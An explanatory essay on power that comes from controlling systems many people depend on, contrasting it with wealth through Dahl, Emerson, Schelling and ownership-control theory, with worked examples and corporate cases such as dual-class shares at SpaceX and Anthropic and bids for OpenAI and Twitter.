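# Power from controlling systems that many people depend on, and how it differs from wealth

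## Wealth, ownership, control and power

A billionaire usually has to pay for each favour, but an engineer who can switch off a service that millions of people use has influence without paying anyone, because those people, and sometimes their governments, have reason to care what the engineer wants.

The engineer's power comes from controlling a system that others rely on. Payment networks, satellite internet services, phone operating systems and AI models are present-day examples, and railways and telephone exchanges were earlier ones. The controller of such a system is whoever can in practice decide how it runs and who may use it. This power is different from wealth, but the two are easy to confuse because controllers are often rich and rich people often own such systems. Sociologists, economists and lawyers have spent about a century distinguishing power from wealth. Much of their vocabulary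 comes from the narrower question of who runs a large company and whether that person needs to own it.

### Four ideas that overlap

Wealth is the market value of the assets that a person or organisation could sell or spend. Houses, shares and cash can all be valued in the same unit and added up, so it makes sense to say that one person is four times as rich as another.

Power has no such unit. Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, defined it as the chance of a person or group carrying out its own will even when others resist, in the translation quoted in Who Rules America's *Studying Power*. A parliamentary majority that passes a tax over the opposition's votes has power in this sense. Weber's "chance" is a probability, so the majority has less power if three of its members are likely to defect.

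The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), turned the idea into something that a researcher could in principle measure. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, although every driver complies, because they would keep to the right anyway. A policeman who sends traffic down a side street does have power, because without him most of the cars would go straight on. A has power over B, on this view, to the extent that A gets B to do something that B would not otherwise do. The amount is a difference between two probabilities:

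M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B does the thing when A acts, and p₂ is the probability that B does it when A does not. Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If a professor's polite request leaves the chance unchanged, M is zero and the request has no power. If a threat to fail Jones raises the chance to 99 in a hundred, M is 0.98.

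Weber's definition depends on somebody's will, while Dahl's measure ignores intent. If a father's request to mow the lawn reliably makes his son go swimming, Dahl calls this negative power. For most purposes, both definitions support the same working definition, in which power is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do, or to stop them from doing what they would.

Wealth is what Dahl calls a base, a resource that someone can draw on to change another person's behaviour. The professor's base is the right to fail a student, and his means is the threat to do so. A base is inert until used, so money in a bank account changes nobody's behaviour until its holder offers, lends or withholds some of it. Using money in these ways can give the holder power. Suppose a householder offers a neighbour $500 to cut down a tree, and the offer raises the chance that the neighbour does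 it from 5 per cent to 80. Dahl measures power by the difference between the two probabilities, which here is 0.75, a good deal of power.

But the householder is $500 poorer afterwards, and a neighbour who refuses is no worse off. The professor spends nothing on his threat and can repeat it to next year's class, while a student who refuses loses something he needs. (A professor who failed people over trifles would probably lose the right to fail anyone, so this source of power can be used up too.) The engineer with the switch is more like the professor than the householder.

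Dahl also explains why power is much harder to rank than wealth. He could be almost certain of getting ten students to turn up for an examination on a Friday afternoon. The New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. Dahl thought it was impossible to say whether he or the police had more power, because there is no valid way to combine the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability on one scale. So anyone who claims that wealth does or does not measure power has to specify the people and the behaviour they mean.

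Dahl used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably, but conceded that they need to be distinguished for other purposes. Influence is the broadest of the three. It covers any effect on what others believe or do, including effects of persuasion or example that the influential person could not produce at will. A columnist whose readers sometimes change their minds has influence. If she could reliably move enough votes to decide an election, and the candidates knew it, most people would call that power.

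Market power is narrower. It is a seller's ability to charge more than competition would allow without losing most customers. Large buyers can have an equivalent power. For example, the owner of the only petrol station on an island could double the price and add the proceeds to her wealth. She could also use the same position to keep the ordinary price but refuse to serve any car with a rival candidate's sticker, and her accounts would not show this use of it.

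### The claim on income and the right to decide

Ownership usually combines an interest in an enterprise, meaning the expectation of benefiting from it, with a set of powers over it. The economist Gardiner Means distinguished the two in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931). When a child inherits a factory, for example, the child holds the interest and a guardian holds nearly all the power. In current terms, equity is a share in a company, which gives a claim on its profits and sometimes voting rights. Control rights are the right to decide how an asset is used, as distinct from the right to its income.

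Means proposed a practical test under which control lies with whoever can actually select a majority of the board of directors, either by holding votes or by pressuring those who hold them. At the Pennsylvania Railroad, control did not lie with the shareholders in any ordinary sense. At the end of 1929 the largest single holder, an employees' savings association, had 0.34 per cent of the stock. The twenty largest holders together had 2.7 per cent, and all the directors combined could not have held more than 0.7 per cent.

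The managers of such a company stayed in charge through the proxy system. Before each annual meeting, they appointed a committee and invited shareholders to sign their votes over to it. A holder of a few hundred shares could sign, stay at home, or attend and cast too few votes to affect the result. The committee therefore controlled most of the votes cast, and the managers could in effect choose their own successors.

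Means and the lawyer Adolf Berle used these statistics in a famous book, *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). Its central claim, quoted in Cheffins and Bank's survey of the evidence, was that the largest American companies had no dominant owners and that control was largely separate from ownership. Later papers disputed how widespread this was. Cheffins and Bank accept that the pattern was never uniform, but still regard the separation as an appropriate reference point for American companies.

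A minority shareholder could defeat a company's management if he was willing to fight. John D. Rockefeller Jr. held 14.5 per cent of the votes in the Standard Oil Company of Indiana when he asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign. Stewart refused and denied him the use of the company's proxy machinery. Rockefeller wrote to the shareholders at his own considerable expense, hired eminent lawyers and won with 59 per cent of all outstanding votes. Means wondered whether a man with less prestige could have done the same with a similar stake. The doubt is fair, because Rockefeller's name probably helped him as well as his money.

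Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, argue that the right to decide is very valuable even when a contract spells out who does what, because no contract covers everything. A contract grants specific rights, and somebody has to decide all the matters it leaves out. They call this remaining authority the residual rights of control and say that it belongs to the owner of the asset.

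Their simplest case is a publisher who contracts with a printer for a fixed number of copies. The book sells unexpectedly well and the publisher wants a second print run, but the contract doesn't provide for one, so whoever owns the press decides. Suppose the extra run would bring in $10,000 more than it costs, and that the two sides evenly split any gain that requires both to agree. If the printer owns the press, he can refuse, so the publisher has to give up $5,000. If the publisher owns the press and could find someone else to run it, he keeps nearly all of the $10,000. The second run happens either way, but ownership changes how the money is divided. That division also affects what people do earlier, because a publisher who expects to lose half the gain from a success has less reason to work to make the book succeed.

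Grossman and Hart "virtually define" ownership as control, whereas Means used the word for holding an interest in a company. Grossman and Hart also assume that shareholders as a group have control and delegate it to the board. The Pennsylvania Railroad fits that assumption poorly. Its shareholders had the right to delegate control, but in practice the board's own nominees collected their votes.

### Power that does not come with title

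The legal owners of a firm may not hold the power in it. Rajan and Zingales, in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, give the example of Saatchi and Saatchi, an advertising agency with few machines worth owning. Institutional investors worried about the agency's direction tried to impose discipline by cutting the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left, and many key executives and some important clients went with him. They had built their work around his talents and would have been much less productive without him, and the investors had no legal right to make them stay.

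*Power in a Theory of the Firm* (Rajan and Zingales, 1998) had earlier set out the theory behind the example. It argued that access to a critical resource can motivate people as economists had expected ownership to, and sometimes does so better. An employee who is given access to the firm's most important machine, client list or idea, and learns to use it well, becomes worth more to the firm than any replacement and can threaten to take her skill elsewhere. Access gives her no such power unless she makes that effort. An owner can withhold the asset without having put in any effort, so power that comes from access gives people a better reason to work at the right thing. Whoever regulates access also has power, because everyone who wants to become valuable in this way needs access first.

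The relation between wealth and this kind of power depends mainly on how people acquire the power. Title to a machine can be bought, but Rajan and Zingales argue that control over a resource like a team's loyalty or work habits has to develop through internal organisation, work rules and incentives. Someone who bought every Saatchi and Saatchi share the day after the chairman left would have got the offices and the name, but fewer clients than the firm had before.

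They also argue that when finance was scarce, a parent company could keep its managers because they had nowhere else to get funds. As finance became easier to raise, a group of managers could leave, borrow money and buy the same kind of equipment. The power that a given sum provides therefore depends partly on who else is offering money.

One departure from one agency illustrates the theory but does not show how common such cases are. The theory does make it less surprising that a chief executive can hold power without direct equity in the company, as Sam Altman did for years at the AI developer OpenAI.

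### Why votes and stakes come apart

Even where power comes with shares, it need not be proportional to them. Suppose that A and B each hold 49 per cent of a company's votes, C holds 2 per cent, and a decision needs more than half. Any two of them can carry the decision but none can do so alone, so C's support is as useful to A as B's.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik devised an index in 1954 that measures this. It is based on every possible order in which the holders could join a coalition one at a time. Three holders, for example, could join in six orders. In each order, the pivotal holder is the one whose arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A holder's index is the share of all orders in which that holder is pivotal.

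| Order of joining | Votes as each joins, up to a majority | Pivotal holder |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 49, then 98 | B |
| A, C, B | 49, then 51 | C |
| B, A, C | 49, then 98 | A |
| B, C, A | 49, then 51 | C |
| C, A, B | 2, then 51 | A |
| C, B, A | 2, then 51 | B |

Each holder is pivotal in two of the six orders, so each has an index of 1/3. If the company is worth $100 million and each stake is worth its proportional share, A's holding is worth $49 million and C's is worth $2 million, but they have equal voting power.

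If B now sells 2 per cent of the company's shares to A, A has 51 per cent, B has 47 and C still has 2. A can win a vote alone, and B and C cannot win without A because they have only 49 per cent between them. A is therefore pivotal in all six orders, so its index rises from 1/3 to 1 and those of B and C fall to zero. B still owns almost half of the company and has a claim on almost half of its profits.

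The index treats every order as equally likely, which is not true of real shareholders. If A and B are sisters who always vote together, C has no power. The index also covers only formal votes, so it would not have measured any influence Rockefeller had through his name. A more serious objection to drawing any lesson about wealth from the index is that the market could price C's power. A would gladly pay far more than $2 million for C's stake, so if investors understood the situation, the stake's price would rise and C's wealth would match C's power. This objection holds whenever the power is for sale, but many companies now have arrangements that prevent such sales.

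### Shares with many votes and shares with none

In a company with dual-class shares, some classes of stock carry more votes per dollar invested than others. Means described an early example, in which the investment bank Dillon, Read controlled Dodge Brothers, a $130 million carmaker, through voting shares that had cost the bank less than $2.25 million. Four-fifths of Dodge's common stock had no vote for directors. New York's stock exchanges disapproved of this arrangement and refused new listings of non-voting common stock.

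Dual-class stock has since become common. In 2025, 41 per cent of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Since 1980, technology companies with dual-class shares have beaten comparable stocks by an average of about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Founder control may not have caused these returns, because the founders of the most sought-after companies are best placed to insist on it. But the figures suggest that many investors will accept income from a company without control over its decisions.

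SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, used the common version of dual-class shares. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* reported in May 2026 that each Class A share has one vote and each Class B share has ten, and that Musk holds around 94 per cent of Class B and controls roughly 85 per cent of the votes. At that ratio, someone who owns all the Class B shares can outvote everybody else even if those shares make up just over an eleventh of the total.

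SpaceX also limited shareholders' ability to sue, the other way small shareholders exert power. At Tesla, Musk's car company, a holder of nine shares sued and got a judge to cancel Musk's 2018 pay package, though an appeal later restored it. Under a provision of Texas law that SpaceX adopted, shareholders must together hold 3 per cent of the stock to sue. Mint expected a valuation of at least $1.5 trillion, at which 3 per cent would cost $45 billion. The Tesla shareholder's power came almost entirely from a legal right, and a rule change can remove such a right without affecting the value of the shares.

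In October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, filed documents for its own sale of shares to the public. Under the structure they describe, the deciding votes belong to shares with no claim on profits, unlike the shares that carry Musk's extra votes. Four of Anthropic's five classes of stock show this arrangement.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
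| A | The public, founders, staff and others | Yes | 49.9 per cent in total, however many shares exist |
| F | One share, held by a company of seven co-founders | None | 50.1 per cent on almost all shareholder matters |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |

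Each of the seven founders would hold about 3.2 per cent of Class A after the offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and those shares would carry 1.6 per cent of the total vote. Their claim on the company's profits is smaller than 3.2 per cent, because Class N shares in the profits too. They have much more voting power than these holdings provide, because any four of them decide how the Class F share votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, and that share outvotes all the others combined. On the matters Class F covers, the founders' company has a Shapley-Shubik power index of 1, and each founder has one-seventh of that, about 14 per cent. Issuing new stock cannot dilute the Class F share, and Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98 per cent of his or her own shares and keep a say in how it votes.

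Means's test gives a different answer about who controls Anthropic, because the trust has the power to select most of the board. The trust's single share gives its trustees no claim on profits. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them, so control may depend on who would side with whom in a dispute. On either reading, the size of each owner's stake in Anthropic would be a poor guide to who can decide what it does.

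The public offering sells only Class A shares, so no stock market will price the Class F or Class T share. The earlier objection that markets price power therefore applies only when someone can buy that power, and the holders of these two shares have reasons to keep them.

These cases all concern power inside a company, over its board and policies. How much power this gives someone outside the company depends on who uses its products and how much worse off they would be without them. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, suggest that an actor controlling AI infrastructure that governments and industries cannot do without could dictate terms to them and resist regulation. The same reasoning would apply to a payment network or a satellite service. The claim to test is that controlling a system that many people depend on gives a power that wealth does not measure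 and cannot reliably buy.

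## How dependence on a system gives its controller power

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) proposed a general theory of power in which party A's power over party B equals B's dependence on A. For example, a builder who needs a loan and can find only one lender will tolerate a lot from that lender. In a city with forty banks, the builder could borrow elsewhere, however rich the lender was.

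B depends more on A the more B wants what A provides, and the harder or more expensive it would be to get it elsewhere. A worker whose only other job offer would mean a two-hour commute depends more on her current employer than a colleague with an offer across the street does.

Like Dahl, Emerson thought that saying someone has power means little without saying over whom, because the same person can dominate one neighbour and take orders from another. He left wealth out of his theory for the same reason. A possession may matter in only some relations. A banker's fortune, for example, gives him no power over someone who doesn't want to borrow.

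He also treated power as a potential, the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. A may have this power for years without using it, and nobody can observe it until A asks for something B would rather not do.

Dependence usually runs both ways. A's power advantage over B is B's dependence on A minus A's dependence on B. When the two are equal, neither has an advantage, but both can still have power over each other. Two business partners who would each go bankrupt without the other can make heavy demands on each other, while two casual acquaintances, who depend on each other equally but very little, can demand almost nothing.

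### How the weaker side can restore balance

Emerson explained changes in power with a story about children. A and B are each other's only playmates, and they take turns choosing the game. Then C moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not with B. A now depends less on B, and Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate, even though neither child had become stronger or richer.

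The weaker side can regain power in four ways, because two factors determine each side's dependence on the other, and either side's dependence can change. The right-hand column below extends Emerson's scheme to shops that take payments through a single network.

| What changes | Among the children | For the shops |
|---|---|---|
| B wants less of what A provides | B loses interest in playing with others | A shop stops selling online |
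| B finds another source | B makes a new friend | A shop signs up with a second network |
| A comes to want more from B | B gives A admiration that A enjoys | Shops offer the network publicity that it values |
| A loses its other sources | B and C deal with A as one | Shops negotiate as a single body |

Forming a coalition is different from making new friends. If B and C start playing together, each has an alternative to A, but they still deal with A separately. In a coalition they make a joint demand, so A can no longer turn to one when the other refuses. Emerson's historical example of a coalition was organised labour.

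People can also make dependence less painful without reducing it. A software firm that objects to a platform's rules might redesign its product so that they no longer get in the way. Emerson called this cost reduction and kept it separate from the four balancing operations, because it leaves the firm just as exposed to the platform's next demand.

He thought that unbalanced relations are unstable, because the weaker side has a reason to escape when the stronger side uses its advantage. But he did not claim to predict how people would escape, and a controller can try to block every way out by making data hard to move, buying promising rivals or forbidding customers to bargain together. An imbalance may therefore last a long time.

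### Large and small trading partners

The economist Albert Hirschman had applied similar reasoning to countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). As the economist Barry Eichengreen described it in 2026, Hirschman's "influence effect" arises when a dominant state arranges its trade so that an interruption would hurt its partners more than itself.

Suppose a small country and a large one trade $1 billion of goods a year, which is half of the small country's foreign trade and 1 per cent of the large country's. If the trade stops, both lose $1 billion of trade, but the small country has to find new partners for half of everything it buys and sells abroad. The large country can therefore threaten to stop trading at little risk to itself. The percentages are only a rough guide. A small country that exports wheat could probably sell it elsewhere at a slightly lower price,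 while one that has planted orchards to suit its neighbour's tastes might have to write them off.

Hirschman's main case was Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours. Ritschl (2001), in *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, tested the claim that Germany had exploited them through trade, using archival records of its foreign exchange balances for 1938 to 1940. He found that trade policies alone had only a small effect on the balances, which is a real problem for the claim that Germany used trade to extract resources. It is less of a problem for the claim that Germany used trade to gain influence, because a state that wants political concessions may choose not to take its partners' money. Ritschl also found that south-eastern Europe had come to depend on Germany partly because its trade with the Soviet Union had collapsed. This fits Emerson's theory quite well,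 since the region became more dependent by losing an alternative.

Hirschman later criticised his earlier work, in *Beyond asymmetry*, for concentrating on the imbalance in dependence between large and small countries. The small country thinks about the relationship constantly while the large one has other concerns, so the small country is likely to work harder to escape than the large one does to prevent it. Judging the large country's power by dependence alone would then overstate it.

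### A worked example

For a system and its users, dependence can be written as a sum of money. Let v be what the system is worth to a client over a year, after paying the usual price. Let a be what the best alternative would be worth, and s the one-off cost of switching to it. The client's dependence, d, is what it would lose in the first year if the supplier cut it off:

d = v − a + s

Emerson did not specify how the determinants of dependence combine, and subtraction is just the simplest way to combine them. A client that expects to be cut off for refusing will accept any demand that costs it less than d. Suppose a supplier has 1,000 identical clients and earns $10 a year in profit from each.

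| | Good alternative | Poor alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the system, v | $100 | $100 |
| Value of the alternative, a | $90 | $40 |
| Switching cost, s | $5 | $20 |
| Dependence of each client, d | $15 | $80 |
| Limit on what the supplier can demand from all clients | $15,000 | $80,000 |
| Supplier's loss if one client leaves | $10 | $10 |
| Supplier's loss if all clients leave | $10,000 | $10,000 |

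The system is equally good and the supplier equally profitable in both columns, but the supplier can impose more than five times as much cost on its clients in the right-hand column, where the alternative is poor. If the supplier's own dependence on each client is $10, its power advantage over that client is $5 with the good alternative and $70 with the poor one.

Now suppose that the supplier threatens to cut off any client that keeps dealing with a certain newspaper, and that stopping would cost each client $50. Clients with the good alternative would leave, but those with the poor one would comply, and the supplier would pay them nothing. An outsider who wanted the same compliance would have to offer each client a little over $50. At $51 each, that comes to $51,000, or about five times the supplier's annual profit, so the supplier itself could not afford to buy this compliance.

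One client that leaves in protest reduces the supplier's profit by a thousandth. If all 1,000 leave, the supplier loses all its profit, but the clients lose a total of $80,000, so they would much rather threaten to leave together than do it. They may do better by jointly funding a better alternative. If the rival system were worth $70 to each of them instead of $40, d would fall from $80 to $50, and the supplier could no longer safely make the newspaper demand. The rival system would protect the clients even if they never used it, as long as they could switch to it.

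The supplier also can't demand as much each year if it repeats the demand, because a client pays the switching cost only once. Leaving for the poor alternative costs a client $60 a year plus the initial $20, which over five years comes to $320, or $64 a year. A client that would accept a single demand costing $70 would leave if it expected the same demand every year. High switching costs therefore give a controller more power over urgent matters than over permanent arrangements.

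### Why a successful threat can be cheap

The outsider in the example makes a promise, and the supplier makes a threat. In *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971), Baldwin credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the point that promises tend to cost more when they succeed and threats when they fail. If 900 of the 1,000 clients comply, the outsider owes $45,900, while the supplier has to cut off the 100 who refused and loses $1,000 in profit. If only 100 comply, the outsider owes $5,100 and the supplier loses $9,000.

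This affects how large an offer or threat people make. Increasing the size of either makes it more likely to work, which means a promise is more likely to have to be paid and a threat is less likely to have to be carried out. Baldwin used the same reasoning to explain why governments enforce laws with penalties. Most people obey, so punishing the few who don't is much cheaper than rewarding everyone else.

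Whether something counts as a threat depends on what the other person expected. A $100 bonus disappoints someone who was counting on $200. Similarly, offering a new client access to a system is a promise, but once the client has built its business around the system, it expects to keep that access, and withdrawing it is a punishment. A supplier can therefore start by giving its service away and gain the ability to threaten its clients later.

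Successful threats are also hard to see because nobody has to carry them out, so counting how often a controller has cut people off could badly understate its power. *Exchange Interdependence and Interfirm Interaction*, which studied how firms treat dependent partners in a simulated distribution channel, offers experimental evidence consistent with this. As a firm's power advantage grew, it made more demands and more appeals to how its partner ought to behave, but contrary to the researchers' prediction, it did not make more use of threats and punishments. Perhaps the weaker firms understood their position without being told, or the participants in the simulation were just being polite.

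The comparison of costs leaves out resentment. Baldwin argued that threats produce fear and resistance, and make people less willing to cooperate on other matters and in future. Clients who give in to a controller's threat could later start paying for a better alternative. Even a threat that succeeds without being carried out may therefore reduce the dependence that made it work.

### When a threat to cut someone off is not credible

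A threat changes a client's behaviour only if the client believes it. If the client thinks there is only an even chance that the supplier will cut it off, a dependence of $80 will make it accept demands costing up to about $40. Schelling noted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) that carrying out a threat after it has failed typically hurts both sides. The threatener therefore has to show that it would be forced to act, or would have good reason to.

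Suppose each client's compliance with the newspaper demand is worth only $1 to the supplier. If the supplier had a single client, cutting it off would mean giving up $10 to punish the loss of $1, and a client that knew this could refuse. But if the supplier has 1,000 clients, and one unpunished refusal would lead the other 999 to refuse, giving up $10 protects $999.

The threat stops being credible when enough clients refuse together. Cutting off 91 of them would cost the supplier $910, while the compliance of the other 909 is worth only $909. So fewer than a tenth of the clients could defeat the demand, even if none of them wanted to leave. If each client's compliance were worth $10 to the supplier, half of them would have to refuse. But each client who refuses risks losing $80 if the others give in, and can avoid that risk by complying, which costs $50.

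A threat also fails if the controller cannot carry it out in practice, perhaps because a court would order it to restore access or the client could get back in through a reseller. It also fails if the client expects to be cut off whatever it does, since compliance would bring no benefit. Meeting some demands would harm the client more than any cut-off. Elliott, writing about economic sanctions, observes that neither pain nor payment will be enough when compliance would make a government lose power or endanger national security. After the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, sanctions cost Iraq roughly half of its pre-war gross national product, but its government refused to give up any Kuwaiti territory.

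A supplier's threat that it "may" cut off a customer is usually weaker than a threat that it "will", because "may" admits that the supplier still has a choice. Schelling found an exception in threats that leave the outcome partly to chance. For example, if a hitchhiker pulls a gun, the driver can drive at full speed until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver doesn't want to crash, but at that speed neither of them can be sure of avoiding it. A supplier could similarly suspend maintenance during a dispute, raising the risk each week of a failure that neither side wants.

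Threats of this kind can also be carried out by accident. Schelling's example is a guard dog that bites some people who were not trespassing. An automated system that suspends users for breaking a rule will also suspend some who followed it, and they may look for an alternative even though nobody meant to threaten them.

### Why the centre of a network is not always powerful

In the worked example, every client deals with the same supplier. Real systems often form networks, in which a user's alternatives depend on other people's alternatives. In *The Distribution of Power in Exchange Networks* (1983), Cook, Emerson, Gillmore and Yamagishi tested whether the most central position in a network has the most power. They had people in linked positions bargain over how to divide points, and found that the most central position was not always the most powerful.

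A simulation by the sociologist Phillip Bonacich (2011), in *Exchange Networks*, shows how such a result can arise. Each linked pair has 24 points to divide, and each actor can complete at most one exchange per round. Actors who are left out make a more generous offer in the next round, and those who found a partner make a less generous one.

In a row of five people who can each trade only with their immediate neighbors, a round of trading can go in only three ways if nobody misses an available trade.

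| Trades in the round | Person left out |
|---|---|
| 1 with 2, and 3 with 4 | 5 |
| 1 with 2, and 4 with 5 | 3 |
| 2 with 3, and 4 with 5 | 1 |

Persons 2 and 4 never miss out on a trade, so they keep lowering their offers. The other three sometimes miss out and have to raise theirs. Person 3 is at the centre and has as many links as 2 or 4, but ends up as weak as the people at the ends of the row. This is because persons 2 and 4 can each turn to someone at the end who has nobody else to trade with, while person 3 can turn only to people who have another option.

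The children's story fits this pattern. With three children in a row, the middle one dominates because the other two have nobody else. Emerson suggested that those two might each find a new friend, which would make a row of five. The same child would still be in the middle, but would no longer have an advantage under the rule of one exchange per round.

That rule matters a great deal. If the five people were instead passing messages from one end to the other, every message would have to go through person 3, who could stop it. Person 3 would then be a chokepoint, a part of a network that most traffic must pass through and that someone can close. A central position gives power over traffic that has no other route. But when firms compete for partners, a well-connected firm in the middle of an industry may have less power than a smaller neighbour whose customers have no other supplier.

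The form of the exchange also matters. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* reports a laboratory test of the prediction that people exploit an advantage less when they exchange favours than when they negotiate binding agreements. The results supported the underlying logic but only some of the specific predictions. Neuhofer (2016), in *Social Exchange Networks*, surveys similar experiments on reciprocity, emotions and cohesion. Knowing who can deal with whom therefore helps to predict power, but it leaves out how people feel about one another. Laboratory experiments also put points at stake rather than livelihoods, and people might behave much more ruthlessly, or more cautiously, when losing a partner could ruin them.

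### Four things a controller can do

A controller can refuse access by turning down a new user, suspending an existing one or closing the whole system. For example, an AI supplier (a company that develops AI models and decides who may use them) can shut a customer's account. The threats in the worked example are threats to refuse access.

A controller can also set terms for the people it lets in, including prices and rules about what they may sell, whom they may work with and how quickly they get served. Terms are usually more flexible than refusal. For example, a controller that delays a client's orders by a day harms the client slightly but keeps its business.

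Running a system often lets the controller observe its users. A payment network can see which shops are losing sales, and a telephone company can see who calls whom. This information also helps the controller choose its demands. Suppose half of the supplier's 1,000 clients have the good alternative and half have the poor one. If the supplier asks all of them for something that costs $50, 500 will leave and it will lose half its profit. If it can tell which clients have the poor alternative, it can ask only those and lose nobody.

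Lastly, a controller can steer users by changing what a system shows, recommends or says. A map application that sends drivers past one shopping centre instead of another changes where they go without threatening or paying anyone. Steering, which researchers have tested in separate experiments, works differently from the other three. A client that receives a demand can compare d with what it would lose by complying, but a user who doesn't notice being steered makes no such comparison. Dependence still matters, because users who do notice will put up with more if the alternatives are poor.

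### Whether this is only monopoly pricing

An economist might say that this is familiar market power, and that d is the most the supplier could add to the price. Emerson acknowledged that his two determinants of dependence look remarkably like supply and demand. On this view, a controller's power is profit it has not yet collected, and the company's share price will include it.

Much of this is right, because money and other demands draw on the same dependence. If the supplier raised its price by $60 a year to clients with the poor alternative, each would be only $20 better off staying than leaving. The demand about the newspaper would then drive them away, because complying costs $50. A monopolist that already charges its customers as much as they will pay has very little left to threaten them with.

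But the controller can choose what to ask for. Emerson deliberately did not limit power to one kind of action, and gave the example of someone drawn into crime by a person they depend on for love and respect. A supplier might want its clients to drop a lawsuit, hand over their customers' records or keep quiet during an election, and such demands would not appear in its accounts.

A controller can also gain far more from a demand than the person who complies loses. Suppose a local newspaper depends on a platform for most of its readers. Dropping one story at the platform owner's demand might cost the newspaper $200 in lost sales, and could save the owner from a criminal investigation. Charging the newspaper $200 more would bring in only $200. Monopoly theory explains quite well why the newspaper would give in, but the price the platform could charge is a poor measure of what the newspaper's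 silence is worth to the owner.

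## What money buys and what it fails to buy

Suppose a rich man who owns no platform wants the local newspaper to drop a story. He could offer the editor money, buy the platform that the newspaper and its readers use, or pay for advertisements in the town denying the story. But the editor may refuse, the newspaper and its readers may leave the platform once he owns it, and his enemies may pay for advertisements defending the story.

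The argument that money does not buy all influence generalises from these failures. Its premises are that some positions of power are not for sale, that buying a system does not guarantee that the people who depend on it will stay, and that money spent on persuasion changes few minds and can be matched by rivals. One good example of any of these would prove the conclusion, but hardly anyone would deny it anyway. It is harder to say which kinds of influence money fails to buy, and how often. Each premise also faces a serious objection.

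### Positions that are not for sale

In *Money and commodities (excerpt from spheres of justice)*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer starts from the common view that money is all-important and asks what it can buy. His book *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the source of the excerpt, argues that every society has "blocked exchanges", things that people may not buy and sell. His list, summarised in the blog post *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), includes human beings, votes, officials' decisions, criminal justice, exemptions from jury duty and military service, political offices, prizes, and love and friendship.

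Money fails to buy some things because the law forbids their sale, and others because payment can't produce them. A citizen could easily sell a vote for $50, so the law has to forbid it. Friendship needs no such ban, because someone who pays for a friend only gets company. Legal bans can also change. In 1863 the Union's draft law let a man pay $300, close to a year's wages for an unskilled labourer, instead of serving in the American Civil War. Congress largely ended this option the following year.

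Walzer was mainly arguing about which sales a society should block. "The morality of the bazaar belongs in the bazaar", he wrote (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Brennan and Jaworski object that what a sale symbolises varies between cultures, so symbolism alone is a poor reason to forbid it. Waldron (1995), in *Money and Complex Equality*, argues that Walzer was wrong to classify goods mainly by whether people can exchange them for money. For the question of what money can buy in practice, a more important objection is that a ban may just lead to a black market or some other way around it, a point the encyclopedia credits to the philosopher Debra Satz.

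Paying a senator for a vote is illegal, but American campaign law allows a way around the ban. In the SpeechNow case, a federal appeals court ruled that the government could no longer enforce its $5,000 limit on donations to groups that spend independently of candidates, as The American Interest's *Courting Corruption* (2017) explains. A donor can therefore give such a group $10 million for advertisements that help the senator, hoping that the senator will be grateful.

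The ban still matters, because the donor has no contract to enforce. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political funding network that wants light regulation of AI, spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida. Donalds then came out in favour of state AI regulations that the network's funders opposed. The network could not sue him for that, as a customer could sue a seller who was paid for one machine and delivered another.

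A holder may also refuse to sell something he could legally sell. In February 2025, Elon Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The board unanimously rejected the offer (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025, *‘OpenAI is not for sale’*). Newser's *OpenAI Board Rejects Bid by Musk-Led Group* (2025) quotes OpenAI's lawyer as writing that the proposal was not in the best interests of OpenAI's mission. Oman Observer's *OpenAI board rejects Musk's $97.4 billion offer* (2025) reports that the company also said any future bid would be disingenuous. Directors of a nonprofit cannot keep the proceeds of a sale, so even a very large offer gives them little personal reason to accept.

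But one refusal does not show that the board would have refused every price. The Edge Malaysia's *OpenAI board rejects US$97.4b Musk bid to take company* (2025) reports that Sam Altman called the bid a competitor's tactic to "slow us down", so OpenAI may have objected to this buyer rather than to selling. The offer may also have been too low. By May 2026 the company's valuation was $852 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, although the two figures are not directly comparable because Musk was bidding for the nonprofit's controlling position and not for every share. A board that cared only about money would also have refused if it expected growth on anything like that scale. Musk also asked a court to remove Altman, and lost in May 2026 when a jury found that he had sued too late.

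Twitter is the best example of money buying control of a system that many people depend on. Politicians, journalists and governments used it every day. In April 2022 its board tried to stop Elon Musk from taking over by adopting a plan to dilute any shareholder who bought more than 15 per cent of the stock without its approval. Ten days later the board agreed to sell him the company for about $44 billion. Directors of an ordinary listed company answer to shareholders, and Twitter's shareholders stood to make a large gain. When Musk tried to withdraw that summer, the company sued to make him complete the purchase.

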